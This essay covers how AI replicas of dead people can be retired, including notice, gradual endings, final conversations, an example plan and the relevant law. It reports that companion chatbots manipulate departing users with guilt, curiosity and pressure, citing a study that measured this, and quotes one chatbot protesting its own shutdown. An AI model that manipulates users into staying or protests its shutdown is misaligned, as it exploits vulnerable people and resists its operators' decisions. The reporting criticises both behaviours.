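The bankruptcy of the DNA-testing company 23andMe is a useful comparison because its customers had also handed over data they could never change. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had stated that the company might sell customers' information along with the business. Each version also stated that the same privacy rules would bind the buyer. The company did not require customers to read the statement, which did not specifically mention bankruptcy until 2022.

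Binding the buyer to the old rules is a good start, but it protects mourners only as well as those rules did. If the seller could train its software on their conversations, the buyer can too. Before a sale, users should have a chance to export and delete their data, and the buyer should take on the seller's duties to give users notice and return their data. Creditors may object that each deletion makes the company less valuable, but they lent money to a business that was looking after other people's recordings, and they should not expect to profit from a dead person's voice in a way that neither that person nor the family accepted.

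### Retirement after inactivity

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think their inactivity rule would help protect the donor's dignity and limit the environmental impact of maintaining large numbers of replicas. The environmental argument is weak for replicas that nobody uses, because most of the computing happens when a replica replies, and an idle one needs little more than storage. Privacy is a better reason for the rule, because a forgotten account still holds the father's messages and a copy of his voice, and nobody is likely to notice if someone breaks into it.

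But mourners often have reasons to return on particular dates. Suppose a woman talks to her husband's replica only on the anniversary of his death, 3 March. One year she is in hospital and misses it. Under a two-year rule like Google's, the replica would become eligible for deletion on the day of her next visit. The provider would think she had lost interest, although she might have been waiting for that day.

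A payment rule can close an unvisited account much sooner than an inactivity rule would. Under Echo4Ever's terms, a customer whose card expired in April could have her account closed in October, five months before the anniversary on which she would have noticed the problem. Barbeau also left long gaps between conversations, and Henry's grandchildren might not use his replica until they were older, so a lack of visits would not have meant that nobody cared about either replica.

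A provider can reduce this risk by checking with people before it deletes an unused replica. After two years without a visit, it could write to the user and any second contact, and let them keep the replica with one click, without opening a conversation. If nobody answered, it could pause the replica for another 15 months, long enough to include at least one more anniversary, and write again before deleting anything. It should then delete the voice model and persona description first and keep the source material longer, because the family might have no other copy. The donor's instructions would take priority over this schedule, so Henry could ask the company to wait until his youngest grandchild was 18, provided he had paid for the storage.

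## How should a replica be ended, and what should it say?

Even when a company gives three months' notice and returns every voicemail, ending a replica well also depends on how quickly the conversations stop and what the replica says in the last one. No study has compared ways of ending a replica, so the evidence comes mostly from AI companions and from the few replica users who have described how they stopped using theirs.

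### How quickly to stop

A sudden stop is usually the worst choice when a company imposes it, as the experiment on advance warning suggests. It makes more sense when the user wants it, because someone who has tried and failed to cut down may find one hard evening easier than six weeks of limits. It can still hurt, though. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married user who wrote "Now I feel empty" after uninstalling an AI chat app. The user had been role-playing a prince protected by a female knight and had noticed that the game was taking up more and more time.

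Setting a fixed end date before the first conversation spares the user from deciding when to end the replica. This could help people who feel responsible for a chatbot. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations, and dreaded leaving it curled up "in the corner of her virtual space forever". A user who has known the end date from the start has less reason to feel that she abandoned the replica.

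Nobody can tell in the first month of grief how long a replica will be useful. An end date chosen then might fall in the week that the user's mother goes into hospital. A countdown can also dominate the conversations, as it did for Joshua Barbeau, who hoarded his remaining conversations.

If a replica is phased out gradually, a user can find out how well she sleeps without it while it still exists. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companion platforms prepare for gradual endings. They suggest running old and new models side by side for a while, or adding "sunset modes" in which the companion acknowledges the coming change.

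A provider should reduce contact with the replica while keeping the likeness unchanged. Withdrawing the voice, then the memory, and then moving the replica to a cheaper model could save money, but a woman whose father had dementia would have to watch his replica lose its words as he did.

Gradual reduction can also drag on. If a user can always add another week, she hasn't really begun to stop, and a company that charges by the month has no reason to hurry her.

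Users who choose when to end a replica can do so once they have got what they wanted from it. IFLScience quotes Barbeau as saying that he had wanted to find "more pieces of the real Jessica" in his own memory, had done that, and had "no need to do it again". But the people who depend most on a replica may never feel ready to end it, and there is little evidence that choosing an ending makes it easier.

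Combining these approaches makes sense for most users. The user decides to stop, agrees with the provider on an end date a few weeks away, and talks to the replica less often until then. The date keeps the reduction from going on indefinitely. If the company is closing, it sets the date, but the user can still choose how often to talk to the replica before then.

### The last conversation

Suppose the daughter is spending her last evening with the replica of her father. The replica could say goodbye as him and make clear that it is about to end. It could chat as usual and say goodnight. Or it could stop speaking as him and tell her that the program is closing.

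A language model has no information about its own retirement unless somebody supplies it. The provider might add the date to the persona description, or a daughter might type, "This is the last time, Dad." The model then generates a likely reply for a character in that position, which may resemble a deathbed scene because its training data includes so many of them from fiction.

Something like this probably explains the last reported words of Samantha, the chatbot companion that Jason Rohrer created for Project December. Futurism reports that when Rohrer told Samantha that OpenAI was forcing him to shut it down, it replied, "Nooooo! Why are they doing this to me?" and added that it would never understand humans. Rohrer had programmed Samantha to be warm and friendly, so a wounded protest was in character and is poor evidence of fear.

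Samantha did not imitate a dead person, and Rohrer knew how the software worked. The same words in the father's voice would be much crueller, because they would make his daughter feel that she was letting him die. If she had chosen the ending herself, the "they" in the protest would mean her. If the company had chosen it, the protest would give her someone to blame. One companion user who blamed the platform described watching "as they tear my companion apart piece by piece", and a replica that protests is likely to provoke the same anger.

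A calm goodbye in the father's voice is easier to defend. If he died suddenly, his daughter may have things to tell him and may badly want an answer. One of the women Li and Lan interviewed had felt forgiven by the replica of her grandmother. She recalled that it also said it wanted to hug her, then added, "I can only hug you in emptiness, I'm sorry." She was deeply moved, so a replica can apparently admit what it lacks and still comfort its user. But she replied, "I'm sorry, grandma", and a replica that apologised for leaving might draw a much more painful apology.

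The objection to a full farewell is that the father never gave one. A sentence such as "I'm proud of you, and it's time to let me go" comforts his daughter because it seems to come from the one person who could give her permission to let go. The software can't determine whether he would have given that permission, and she may remember the sentence as the last thing he told her.

If a replica talks about leaving, the mourner has to go through the death again, or for the first time if they weren't there when the person died. Some mourners may want that. A therapist can prepare them for it and stay in the room, but a company can't do that for everyone who uses its app.

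Knox and colleagues suggest that a positive story about why an AI companion is leaving could make parting easier, but such a story would suit a replica badly. Their example is the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children were distressed when a neglected one died, but some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away. If a replica said it was moving to the coast, the daughter would know that this wasn't true of her father, and a child like Sam might believe it and wait for a visit.

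Having the replica stop speaking as the dead person is the most honest choice, but the timing matters. An unexpected company announcement in the middle of the last conversation would interrupt the bereaved person when they were least ready for it.

The provider can explain the ending plainly before and after the last conversation. Beforehand, it tells a daughter, in its own name, that this conversation will be the last. She then talks to the replica as on any other evening, and when she says goodnight, it says goodnight. Afterwards, the provider confirms that the replica has ended. The ordinary goodnight doesn't deceive her, because she already knows it is the last one.

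Some questions should still make the replica drop the character immediately. If she asks whether it is frightened, or whether her father forgives her for switching it off, it could reply, "I'm a computer program, not your dad. Switching me off doesn't hurt him." It should also drop the character if she mentions wanting to die.

The replica also shouldn't promise to be there later. In Nieman Storyboard's reprint, when Barbeau said he was going to do some other things for a while, the replica of Jessica Pereira told him to do whatever he wanted and said he deserved happiness, but then added, "I will be here waiting for you." Without that promise, the reply would have been a good goodbye.

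### Goodbyes designed to keep people talking

Many companion apps earn more when people stay longer, so they have a commercial reason to make goodbyes difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges with a companion, then sent a goodbye themselves, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app and classified the 1,200 replies by hand.

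The replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The share differs between versions of the paper, and "nearly half" still appears in the latest version's closing discussion, but that version's counts for each app support the lower figures.

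De Freitas and colleagues then ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent it a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Jessie's wording | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after it |
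|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 13% | Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
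| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

The audit percentages add up to more than 100, presumably because some replies used several tactics. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages.

People stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness rather than enjoyment. The hint of "one more thing" made them curious, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and found that 75% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered courteously, including one who reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

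The second experiment used only the "one more thing" reply. It worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic can work without a long relationship.

In the third experiment, people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grab and 70 after the plea not to leave. After "one more thing" it was 43, which did not differ significantly from neutral. That tactic was the most effective but carried no clear penalty for the company, so providers can't rely on complaints to reveal it.

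None of the participants was talking to a replica. But if a stranger's "one more thing" can keep people in a chat, the same words in a dead father's voice would be very hard to ignore. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed with Jessie. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that it would, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. The daughter had a lifelong relationship with her father, so if his replica said it needed her, guilt could keep her talking even though it didn't keep strangers talking to Jessie.

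A webinar summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity has less effect on people who suspect a chatbot is manipulating them. Such suspicion may protect users of a companion app, but it is likely to protect a mourner less, because she has little reason to distrust phrases her father used.

A provider might produce these goodbyes without meaning to. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the goodbyes result from developers' instructions or from how companies train the models. A provider should therefore repeat the audit on its own replicas. If one goodbye in 100 goes wrong, a test of 200 would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one bad goodbye. But a company that passed the test by luck and then retired 2,000 replicas would send a bad goodbye to about 20 people.

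Users often correct a replica that sounds wrong, as one woman in Li and Lan's study did when she told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." They can't correct its last message after the replica has ended, so it is safer to write that message in advance and let the user read it, change it or refuse it. Some people will find a goodbye they approved in advance hollow, and they could choose to end with their own words and no reply.

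### Four principles for ending an AI companion

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have tried to design a complete ending. They developed four principles from their study of companion forums and drew mock-up screens for an imaginary cloud-shaped companion. The screens are meant for discussion, and nobody has tested whether they help people. They are also designed for AI companions, not replicas of the dead.

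The first principle is closure instead of ambiguous loss. The system says clearly that the relationship is ending and lets the user start the process. On one screen, the cloud suggests ending a relationship that has had "a beginning, a middle, and an end". The second principle is restoration instead of rumination, which draws on the dual process model of grief. The system supports both mourning and getting on with life, so another screen lists things the user has recently done for other people, such as checking in with family.

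The third principle is practice instead of artificial intimacy, so the app uses role-play to rehearse real conversations and always shows a label and an exit button on the screen. The fourth is relatedness instead of dependency, so the app encourages the user to contact a friend and opens a message for her to write.

Closure and relatedness are good goals for ending a replica too. After the last conversation, the daughter's app could offer to open a message to her brother. Practice is a poor fit because she isn't rehearsing for a future talk with her father. A replica that looked like a cloud would defeat its purpose, but the label and exit button would still be useful. The list of achievements would probably annoy a widow of 70, though it might encourage a shy student.

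In the mock-ups, the companion sometimes proposes the ending. A replica of a father that did this would be telling his daughter, as her father, that she no longer needs him. A provider that wants to suggest she stop using the replica should do so in its own name.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues are wary of applying the idea of continuing bonds to AI companions, because keeping mementos of a chatbot might prolong dependence on it. But the daughter's bond with her father existed long before the replica, so a good ending can direct her to his letters and voicemails as well as to living people.

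Some users have nobody else to turn to. A cheerful suggestion to contact a friend could make their last evening with the replica worse, and the provider would do better to offer a bereavement group or a volunteer who will phone.

### Ceremonies

In the MaNana story by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, Bianca wants a meaningful way to say goodbye to the replica of her grandmother Laura. Since the carbonara advertisement, she has seen the replica as a puppet of big corporations, and she wouldn't enjoy it even if she paid the 50 euros a month to remove the advertisements. If the app added a farewell speech in Laura's voice, it might not give Bianca the goodbye she wants, because it would come from the same replica.

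Bianca might make amends to Laura by cooking the carbonara properly for people who knew her grandmother, playing one of Laura's real voice messages, and deleting the replica before they sit down to eat. The replica wouldn't have to say anything.

In a University of Cambridge announcement, Hollanek suggested ending a replica with "a form of digital funeral" or another ceremony suited to the people involved. He and Nowaczyk-Basińska draw on Katie Gach and Jed Brubaker, who describe deleting a dead person's online profile as a community ritual. When a user dies, Facebook offers a choice between turning the profile into a memorial and deleting it. Gach examined these choices in *How to Delete the Dead* (2021) through almost 150 hours of interviews with 76 people.

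Sharing the deletion of the replica would spare the daughter from pressing the button alone and wondering afterwards whether she had betrayed her father. Her brother, who disliked the replica, could help to end it without pretending that he had ever used it. But a ceremony also exposes something private, and nobody should have to invite relatives or let them read the conversations in order to say goodbye.

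People already hold ceremonies for machines. Buddhist priests in Japan have held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, after repairs became difficult and owners had to accept that theirs would not work again. The owners could mourn without a farewell speech from the dogs. Users of the companion app Soulmate also held digital funerals when it closed.

Unlike a robot dog, however, the father has already had a funeral. Calling the replica's ending a second funeral could suggest that he has died again. A family could avoid this by treating it as the end of a practice, like clearing out his workshop, and spending the time on things he really said. A provider might suggest ideas, but it shouldn't require a ceremony or charge for one.

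### An example of a six-week retirement

The following plan illustrates how the suggestions above could be combined, but nobody has tested it. The daughter has talked to the replica for two years, usually at about eleven at night. She has decided to stop, and her mother has agreed to its deletion. The company has a support worker called Ruth.

**Week 1.** The company writes in its own name, without using the father's voice or picture:

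*You have asked us to retire the replica of your father. Its last day will be 14 June. Until then it will work as usual and we will not charge you. You can choose an earlier date, or pause instead. Ruth, a member of our staff, will help you and can phone you this week.*

Ruth asks the daughter who else knows about the replica, whether any important dates are coming up, and who could be with her on the last evening. The daughter downloads her father's texts and voicemails and checks that they open. If 14 June turns out to be his birthday, Ruth offers another day.

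**Weeks 2 to 5.** The daughter chooses to talk on three nights a week for a fortnight and then on one. The replica keeps its full voice and memory, and doesn't mention the schedule. When she says goodnight, it says goodnight without adding a question. On the other nights, she sees a short notice:

*You chose to keep tonight free. Ruth is available until nine. The crisis line below is open all night.*

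If she finds these nights unbearable, she can tell Ruth, and they can slow or stop the process. The company should not treat this as a failure or use it to sell her another year.

**The pause option.** At the end of week 4, Ruth asks whether she still wants to finish in June. If she isn't sure, the company pauses the replica and writes:

*The replica is paused until 1 September. We have not deleted anything, and this is not a goodbye. In August we will ask whether you want to restart it or retire it.*

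Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn against endings that seem reversible, so the company should never offer a pause as a softer farewell. A retirement has a date after which the replica won't return, whereas a pause only has a date for a decision.

**The last evening.** Before the conversation opens, she reads:

*This is the last conversation. You can take as long as you like tonight, or skip it. Afterwards, the replica will not be available again.*

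Her mother is in the next room. The daughter tells the replica about her day and, if she wants to, the things she never told her father. She has already approved its final reply: *Night, love. Sleep well.* She could choose to hear one of his real voicemails instead, but she and Ruth should listen to it first, since many voicemails end by asking the other person to call back. When she closes the conversation, the company confirms what has happened:

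*The replica has ended. Your father's texts and voicemails are in the folder you saved on 10 May. Ruth will phone you tomorrow at ten, as you arranged.*

**If she is in danger.** At any point in the six weeks, if she writes that she wants to die, the replica drops the character:

*I'm a computer program, and you need to talk to a person now. If you might hurt yourself, call emergency services. You can also call the crisis line on this screen, and I can connect you to our on-call counsellor.*

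Letting her father's voice ask her to stay alive is risky, because the model might say something terrible, and a daughter who wants to join her father could hear it as an invitation. The company pauses the retirement and deletes nothing until she and a clinician have discussed what to do next. It needs to arrange the counsellor before it offers anyone a retirement, because a promise of human help is dangerous if nobody answers.

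Ruth phones the next day and again two weeks later. She also offers a call on the anniversary of the father's death, which the daughter can decline. Sixty days after the original request, the company confirms that it has deleted the persona description, the voice model and the backups, so that the daughter doesn't have to wonder whether the replica still exists.

If each user needed two hours of Ruth's time, a company closing with 2,000 users would need 4,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time for six weeks. A small provider could not manage that, but it could offer calls to people who ask for them and arrange in advance for a bereavement charity to support others. It should still give everyone the plain notices and the crisis contacts.

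Many users will want much less than this. Anthony, who feels he is outgrowing the replica of his cousin, might prefer to save their real messages and cancel the same evening. The company should let him do that without first making him talk to Ruth or the replica.

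## What does the law require when a replica is ended?

Ruth's phone calls and the six-week plan depend on a willing provider. Hardly any law specifically addresses replicas of the dead, so a family that wants to compel a provider to act has to rely on data, consumer, inheritance or bankruptcy law. Different laws apply depending on whether the daughter wants the company to keep her father's replica running, stop it, hand over the material or erase everything.

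### Keeping a replica running

No general rule in the European Union, the United States or China requires a provider to run a replica indefinitely, and services of this kind often disappear. A Swiss study cited in *Post-mortem data* (Chatellier, 2025), an article for the French data protection authority, found that half of 658 death-related digital tools and services no longer existed in 2024.

A user who loses a replica can usually claim only money. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 protects consumers who pay for a digital service, and many who provide personal data instead of paying. If the provider ends the service early, the consumer can end the contract and recover what they paid for the remaining period.

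The directive also covers updates. A provider can make changes beyond those needed to keep the service working properly only if the contract gives a valid reason for them and the provider tells the customer. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the customer has 30 days to leave without charge, unless the provider lets her keep the old version at no extra cost. A daughter whose father's replica stopped teasing her after an update could therefore leave, though she might have to persuade a court that the change made the service worse. She couldn't make the company bring the old replica back.

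An American customer depends mainly on her contract, which may promise as little as StoryFile's does. California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47, which regulate companion chatbots, require providers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but as enacted, neither requires providers to warn users before closing.

China does require a warning. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in a continuing emotional exchange, which fits commercial replicas well. They exclude work assistants and question-answering tools that involve no such exchange. It is less clear how they apply when someone gets a general chatbot such as Doubao to imitate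 her grandmother.

Article 20 requires a provider to tell users before it withdraws a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it could not warn them. It sets no minimum notice period, so a company that gave two days' notice could argue that it had complied. The article doesn't require refunds either. Penalties under the measures usually start with a warning and an order to correct the fault. A provider that refuses to correct it, or commits a serious breach, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed.

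The measures can also end a replica, because a provider that discovers a serious safety risk must take steps such as restricting or suspending the service. The companies that closed Li Linlin's AI boyfriend and other companions were responding to the new restrictions. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares an earlier draft of the measures with the two American laws. In Xin's account, the American laws leave users to decide how close a relationship with an AI should become and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. Chinese mourners therefore have a clearer right to a warning before a replica is ended, but they may also be more likely to lose the replica.

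### Stopping a replica

A living user can generally cancel her own contract. China's measures also protect her when she tries to leave a conversation. If she asks to stop by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not continue the exchange to keep her there. That seems to rule out the "one more thing" goodbye that was so effective at keeping users talking in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. But the measures don't settle who may have the replica itself retired.

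They also prohibit providers from offering virtual relatives or partners to minors, so an eight-year-old like Sam could not lawfully use a replica of his mother. The earlier draft would also have barred services that simulate an elderly user's relatives (Mayer Brown, 2026). The final text instead requires providers to give older users guidance and prominent warnings about risks. This is better for existing users, because the ban could have taken replicas of husbands and wives away from many of the people most likely to be widowed.

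A relative who wants to stop somebody else's replica has a harder task. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the data of living people and leaves each member state to decide what happens to the data of the dead. France legislated on this in 2016. Article 85 of its data protection act lets people leave directives about keeping, deleting or passing on their data after they die. They can register these with a company that holds the data, or leave them with a notary. The act also provides for a national register of general directives, but Chatellier reports that by February 2025 the government had not issued the decrees needed to create it.

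In France, if a man left no directives about his data, his heirs can close his accounts and oppose further processing of his data. This is probably the closest French law comes to giving relatives a right to stop a replica. However, legislators were thinking of accounts that outlive their owners, whereas a replica that his daughter, herself an heir, starts after his death is a new use of his data. The rule may well still apply, because a provider that uses his voice and messages is processing his data, but heirs who disagree have to ask a court to decide.

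Other European countries have different rules. According to the University of Tartu, Estonia protects a dead adult's data for 10 years and a dead minor's for 20, and anyone who processes the data during that time needs a legal basis. Kozlovski and colleagues explain that Italy lets heirs exercise the dead person's data rights, while the United Kingdom leaves the matter to contract. They add that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that an attack on a dead relative's memory can violate a living person's right to private life. That might help a family hurt by a public video, but probably not a brother who simply dislikes a private replica.

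Chinese law gives close relatives a more direct claim. The Civil Code protects people's names, images and reputations, and CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) describes how AI has made these rights easier to infringe. The Code also lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's name, image, reputation or privacy. Qiao Renliang's father would have had a plausible case against whoever made the synthetic video of his son.

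A separate Chinese draft on digital humans would require a person's specific consent before anyone modelled them, and deletion if they withdrew that consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. This would let donors change their minds while they were alive. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and the draft was still not law in July.

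*A Right to Be Left Dead* finds that in the United States, claims based on dignity and privacy mostly end at death, while property rights often survive. States that restrict replicas of the dead have therefore tended to treat a person's identity as property, which suits a film star's estate much better than a bus driver's family.

| State law | Whom it protects | What it restricts | Would it stop a private replica of a bus driver? |
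|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1836 (2024) | Dead people whose identity has commercial value | Realistic replicas of voice or likeness in audiovisual works and sound recordings, for 70 years after death | Almost certainly not |
| New York (2020) | People who regularly act, sing, dance or play an instrument | Realistic computer-generated performances | No |
| Louisiana (2022) | Individuals, for 50 years after death | Unauthorised commercial use of identity, including digital replicas | Perhaps, if selling the service counts as commercial use |

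California's AB 1836 lets the rights holder claim at least $10,000 from anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead celebrity's voice or likeness without consent. It was meant for cases like a studio putting a dead actor in a new film. A dead singer's family couldn't use it against a text-only chatbot, because text doesn't reproduce a voice or a face.

A regulator might be able to act when relatives cannot. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation" if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Kozlovski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether bereavement is such a situation. If it is, a regulator could act against a replica that pleads with mourners to stay. Proving significant harm would still be difficult, because the harm may be slight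 on any one evening and build up over many.

### Getting the material back

The GDPR gives the daughter rights over her own messages in the company's logs, even though it gives her father none. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. That data includes what she typed and the stored notes about her new job and her quarrel with her brother. It probably also includes many of the replica's replies, because advice about her job is information about her even if software wrote it. She also has a right to receive the data she provided in a format that another service can read, so she could transfer her half of the conversation but not the replica's.

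Her father's voicemails are less straightforward. A message in which he asks about her exam is partly information about her, but one in which he only complains about his dentist may not be. Under the Digital Content Directive, a customer who ends a contract because the service was faulty or changed for the worse can usually recover content she uploaded or created that isn't personal data. The GDPR does not treat information about the dead as personal data, so the message about the dentist should fall under this rule. She probably can't recover the voice model under either law, because the company made it.

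Other people's rights limit what data a daughter can get from the company that runs the replica. If the replica contains her brother's messages about his divorce, the company has to consider his privacy before it gives her a copy. He can also ask the company for the messages himself, even if he has never had an account. The GDPR applies to the company when she uploads a family chat, even though it doesn't apply to her keeping the chat on her phone for private purposes.

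American law focuses on accounts that belonged to the dead person. Most states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which lets an executor or similar representative ask companies for a dead customer's digital property. In Maine, a company can give the representative full access to the account, enough access to do the job, or a copy of everything the customer could have seen, according to *Privacy in Death* (2024). Private messages have stronger protection. In Alabama, a representative can read them only with clear written permission, according to Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws*.

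Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. *Your Digital Life* objects that it gives companies' terms of service too much control and leaves loopholes that push families into court. *Beyond the Grave* argues that it gives privacy too much weight and prevents executors from doing their work. Replicas are a reason to keep some of that privacy protection, because an executor who could easily obtain every message a man had sent could also upload them all to a company that makes replicas, including messages to people who knew nothing about the upload.

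The Act would help Rebecca more than the daughter. Henry bought the account with Stay, so under American law his executor could ask the company to close it. The daughter's account is her own and she is alive, so an executor has no power over it. She would have to rely on her contract or on a state privacy law. California's law gives consumers the right to see and delete their data, but it generally applies only to businesses that have more than about $26 million in annual revenue or trade in personal data on a large scale. A provider with a few thousand users could easily fall below both thresholds.

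In China, Article 16 of the interim measures lets users copy their chat records and other past interaction data. It doesn't mention material about a third person, so a user might get her conversations with the replica more easily than the recordings she uploaded to make it.

### Erasing a replica

The same article lets Chinese users delete their interaction data. It also bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information in that data without the user's separate consent, unless another law allows it. In the EU, the daughter can withdraw her consent and ask the company to erase her data, although the company may keep records it needs for tax or a legal claim. Her brother can ask it to erase his messages. Neither has a GDPR right to erase their father's data as such, so they would need a national rule like the French one or a promise in the contract.

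Such rights are hard to apply to a model that a company has already trained on the data, since the only complete remedy, as Tech Policy Press points out, is to retrain it from scratch. This matters less for a typical replica, because once the company deletes the persona description and the messages, the general model has nothing left to imitate the father with, unless he was famous enough to be in its training data already.

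Erasure is most urgent when a company goes bankrupt, because its customers' data may be one of the few things it can still sell. Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy prohibited the transfer of personal information can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. The rule gives much weaker protection if the policy allowed the data to be sold along with the business, as 23andMe's did.

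The safeguard also uses a narrow definition of personal information, centred on names, addresses and similar details that customers gave to get a service for themselves or their families. Neither the father nor the brother was ever a customer, so it is doubtful whether the safeguard protects the father's voice or the messages about the divorce.

### Proposals for a right to stay dead

In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025) proposes a "digital right to be dead". This would be a right to have the dead person's source data deleted, rather than a right to decide in a will whether anyone may make a replica. She thinks existing law is probably enough to deal with unauthorised commercial uses.

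Her proposal is easier to carry out than a clause that only forbids replicas, because an executor could ask an email company to delete a man's messages without having to find out whether anyone had already made a chatbot from them. But the messages most useful for a replica are often held by someone else, as Jessica Pereira's were by Joshua Barbeau. The right would not have prevented Barbeau's replica unless it covered such copies, and then it would also destroy a mourner's letters from the person she loved.

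Deletion also removes too much for someone who objects only to being replicated. A father who wants his children to keep his voicemails, but not to use them to build a replica, would have to choose between protecting himself and leaving his children something to remember him by.

*A Right to Be Left Dead* suggests a narrower right modelled on property law, with rules about written instructions, how long the right lasts and whether the person used their identity commercially while alive. The right is kept narrow so that the dead don't control the living for too long. Rights over a dead person's image can restrict free speech, and historians need to be able to revise the reputations of presidents and pop stars. This is a strong objection to a broad right for public figures, but a much weaker one to a bus driver's refusal to become a chatbot, because stopping a private replica of him would have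 little effect on public debate. Yet a test of commercial use would probably protect the pop star and exclude the bus driver.

Both proposals are mainly about whether people may make a replica. They would do little for someone who has already depended on one for two years and whose provider is running out of money. Luxembourg's commercial code is a more useful model for that situation. Since 2013, it has let people reclaim their data from a bankrupt company if they pay the cost of recovering it and the data can be separated from everyone else's.

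### One insolvency in two countries

Suppose the daughter's provider becomes insolvent. She still talks to her father's replica every night and finds it hard to sleep without it. She paid $240 in advance for a year and has nine months left. Her brother wants the replica gone, and it contains some of his messages about his divorce. Their father left no instructions. An AI companion company funded by advertising has offered to buy the business.

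Castex, Harbinja and Rossi (2017) compared how American and French law handle a person's data after death. They distinguished treating the data as a matter of privacy and data protection from treating it as part of an inheritance. France put its rule in a data protection act, while most American states put theirs in the law of estates. The difference affects both the daughter and her brother.

In California, the company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and looks for a buyer. It can abandon the daughter's contract, which would leave her with a claim for money. Because she paid in advance for a personal service, her claim to the $180 for the unused months ranks ahead of ordinary unsecured debts, up to a limit of $3,800 per person, but behind a lender with a claim on the company's assets. She can tell the court that losing the replica would hurt her, but no rule makes her dependence a reason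 to keep it running. The state's law on companion chatbots doesn't entitle her to a warning.

If her father's recordings exist only on the company's servers, she can argue that they never belonged to the company and that its creditors have no right to them. The argument is reasonable, but she may need a lawyer to make it. California's privacy act doesn't apply to a company this small, so she can't use it to get a copy.

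Her brother has even fewer legal options, because their father was not a performer, the replica is private, and no executor has power over his sister's account. He can ask the court to exclude his messages from the sale, but if the privacy policy allowed the company to sell its data, the buyer may well get them. In this version, the daughter could keep talking to the replica under the new owner, with advertisements in her father's voice.

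**France.** Suppose the family lives in Lyon and the company is French. A court puts the company into liquidation and appoints a liquidator, who can end the daughter's contract. She can claim for the nine unused months, but may recover little. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the replica running for her sake here either.

She has a much better chance of getting a copy of her data. The GDPR still applies to a company in liquidation, so she can ask the liquidator for her messages and the stored notes about her. Her brother can ask the liquidator to erase his own messages, even though he was never a customer. The buyer would need a lawful reason to use either sibling's data for advertising.

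As an heir, the brother can try to stop all use of their father's data. The daughter is also an heir and wants the use to continue. If they can't agree, a court has to decide how a rule from 2016 applies to a replica that didn't exist then. If he wins, she would lose the replica even if the buyer was willing to keep it.

But the hearing might take months, and the company rents its servers by the month. If nobody pays the bill, the replica will stop before the judge decides, and the daughter will have only what she has already downloaded.
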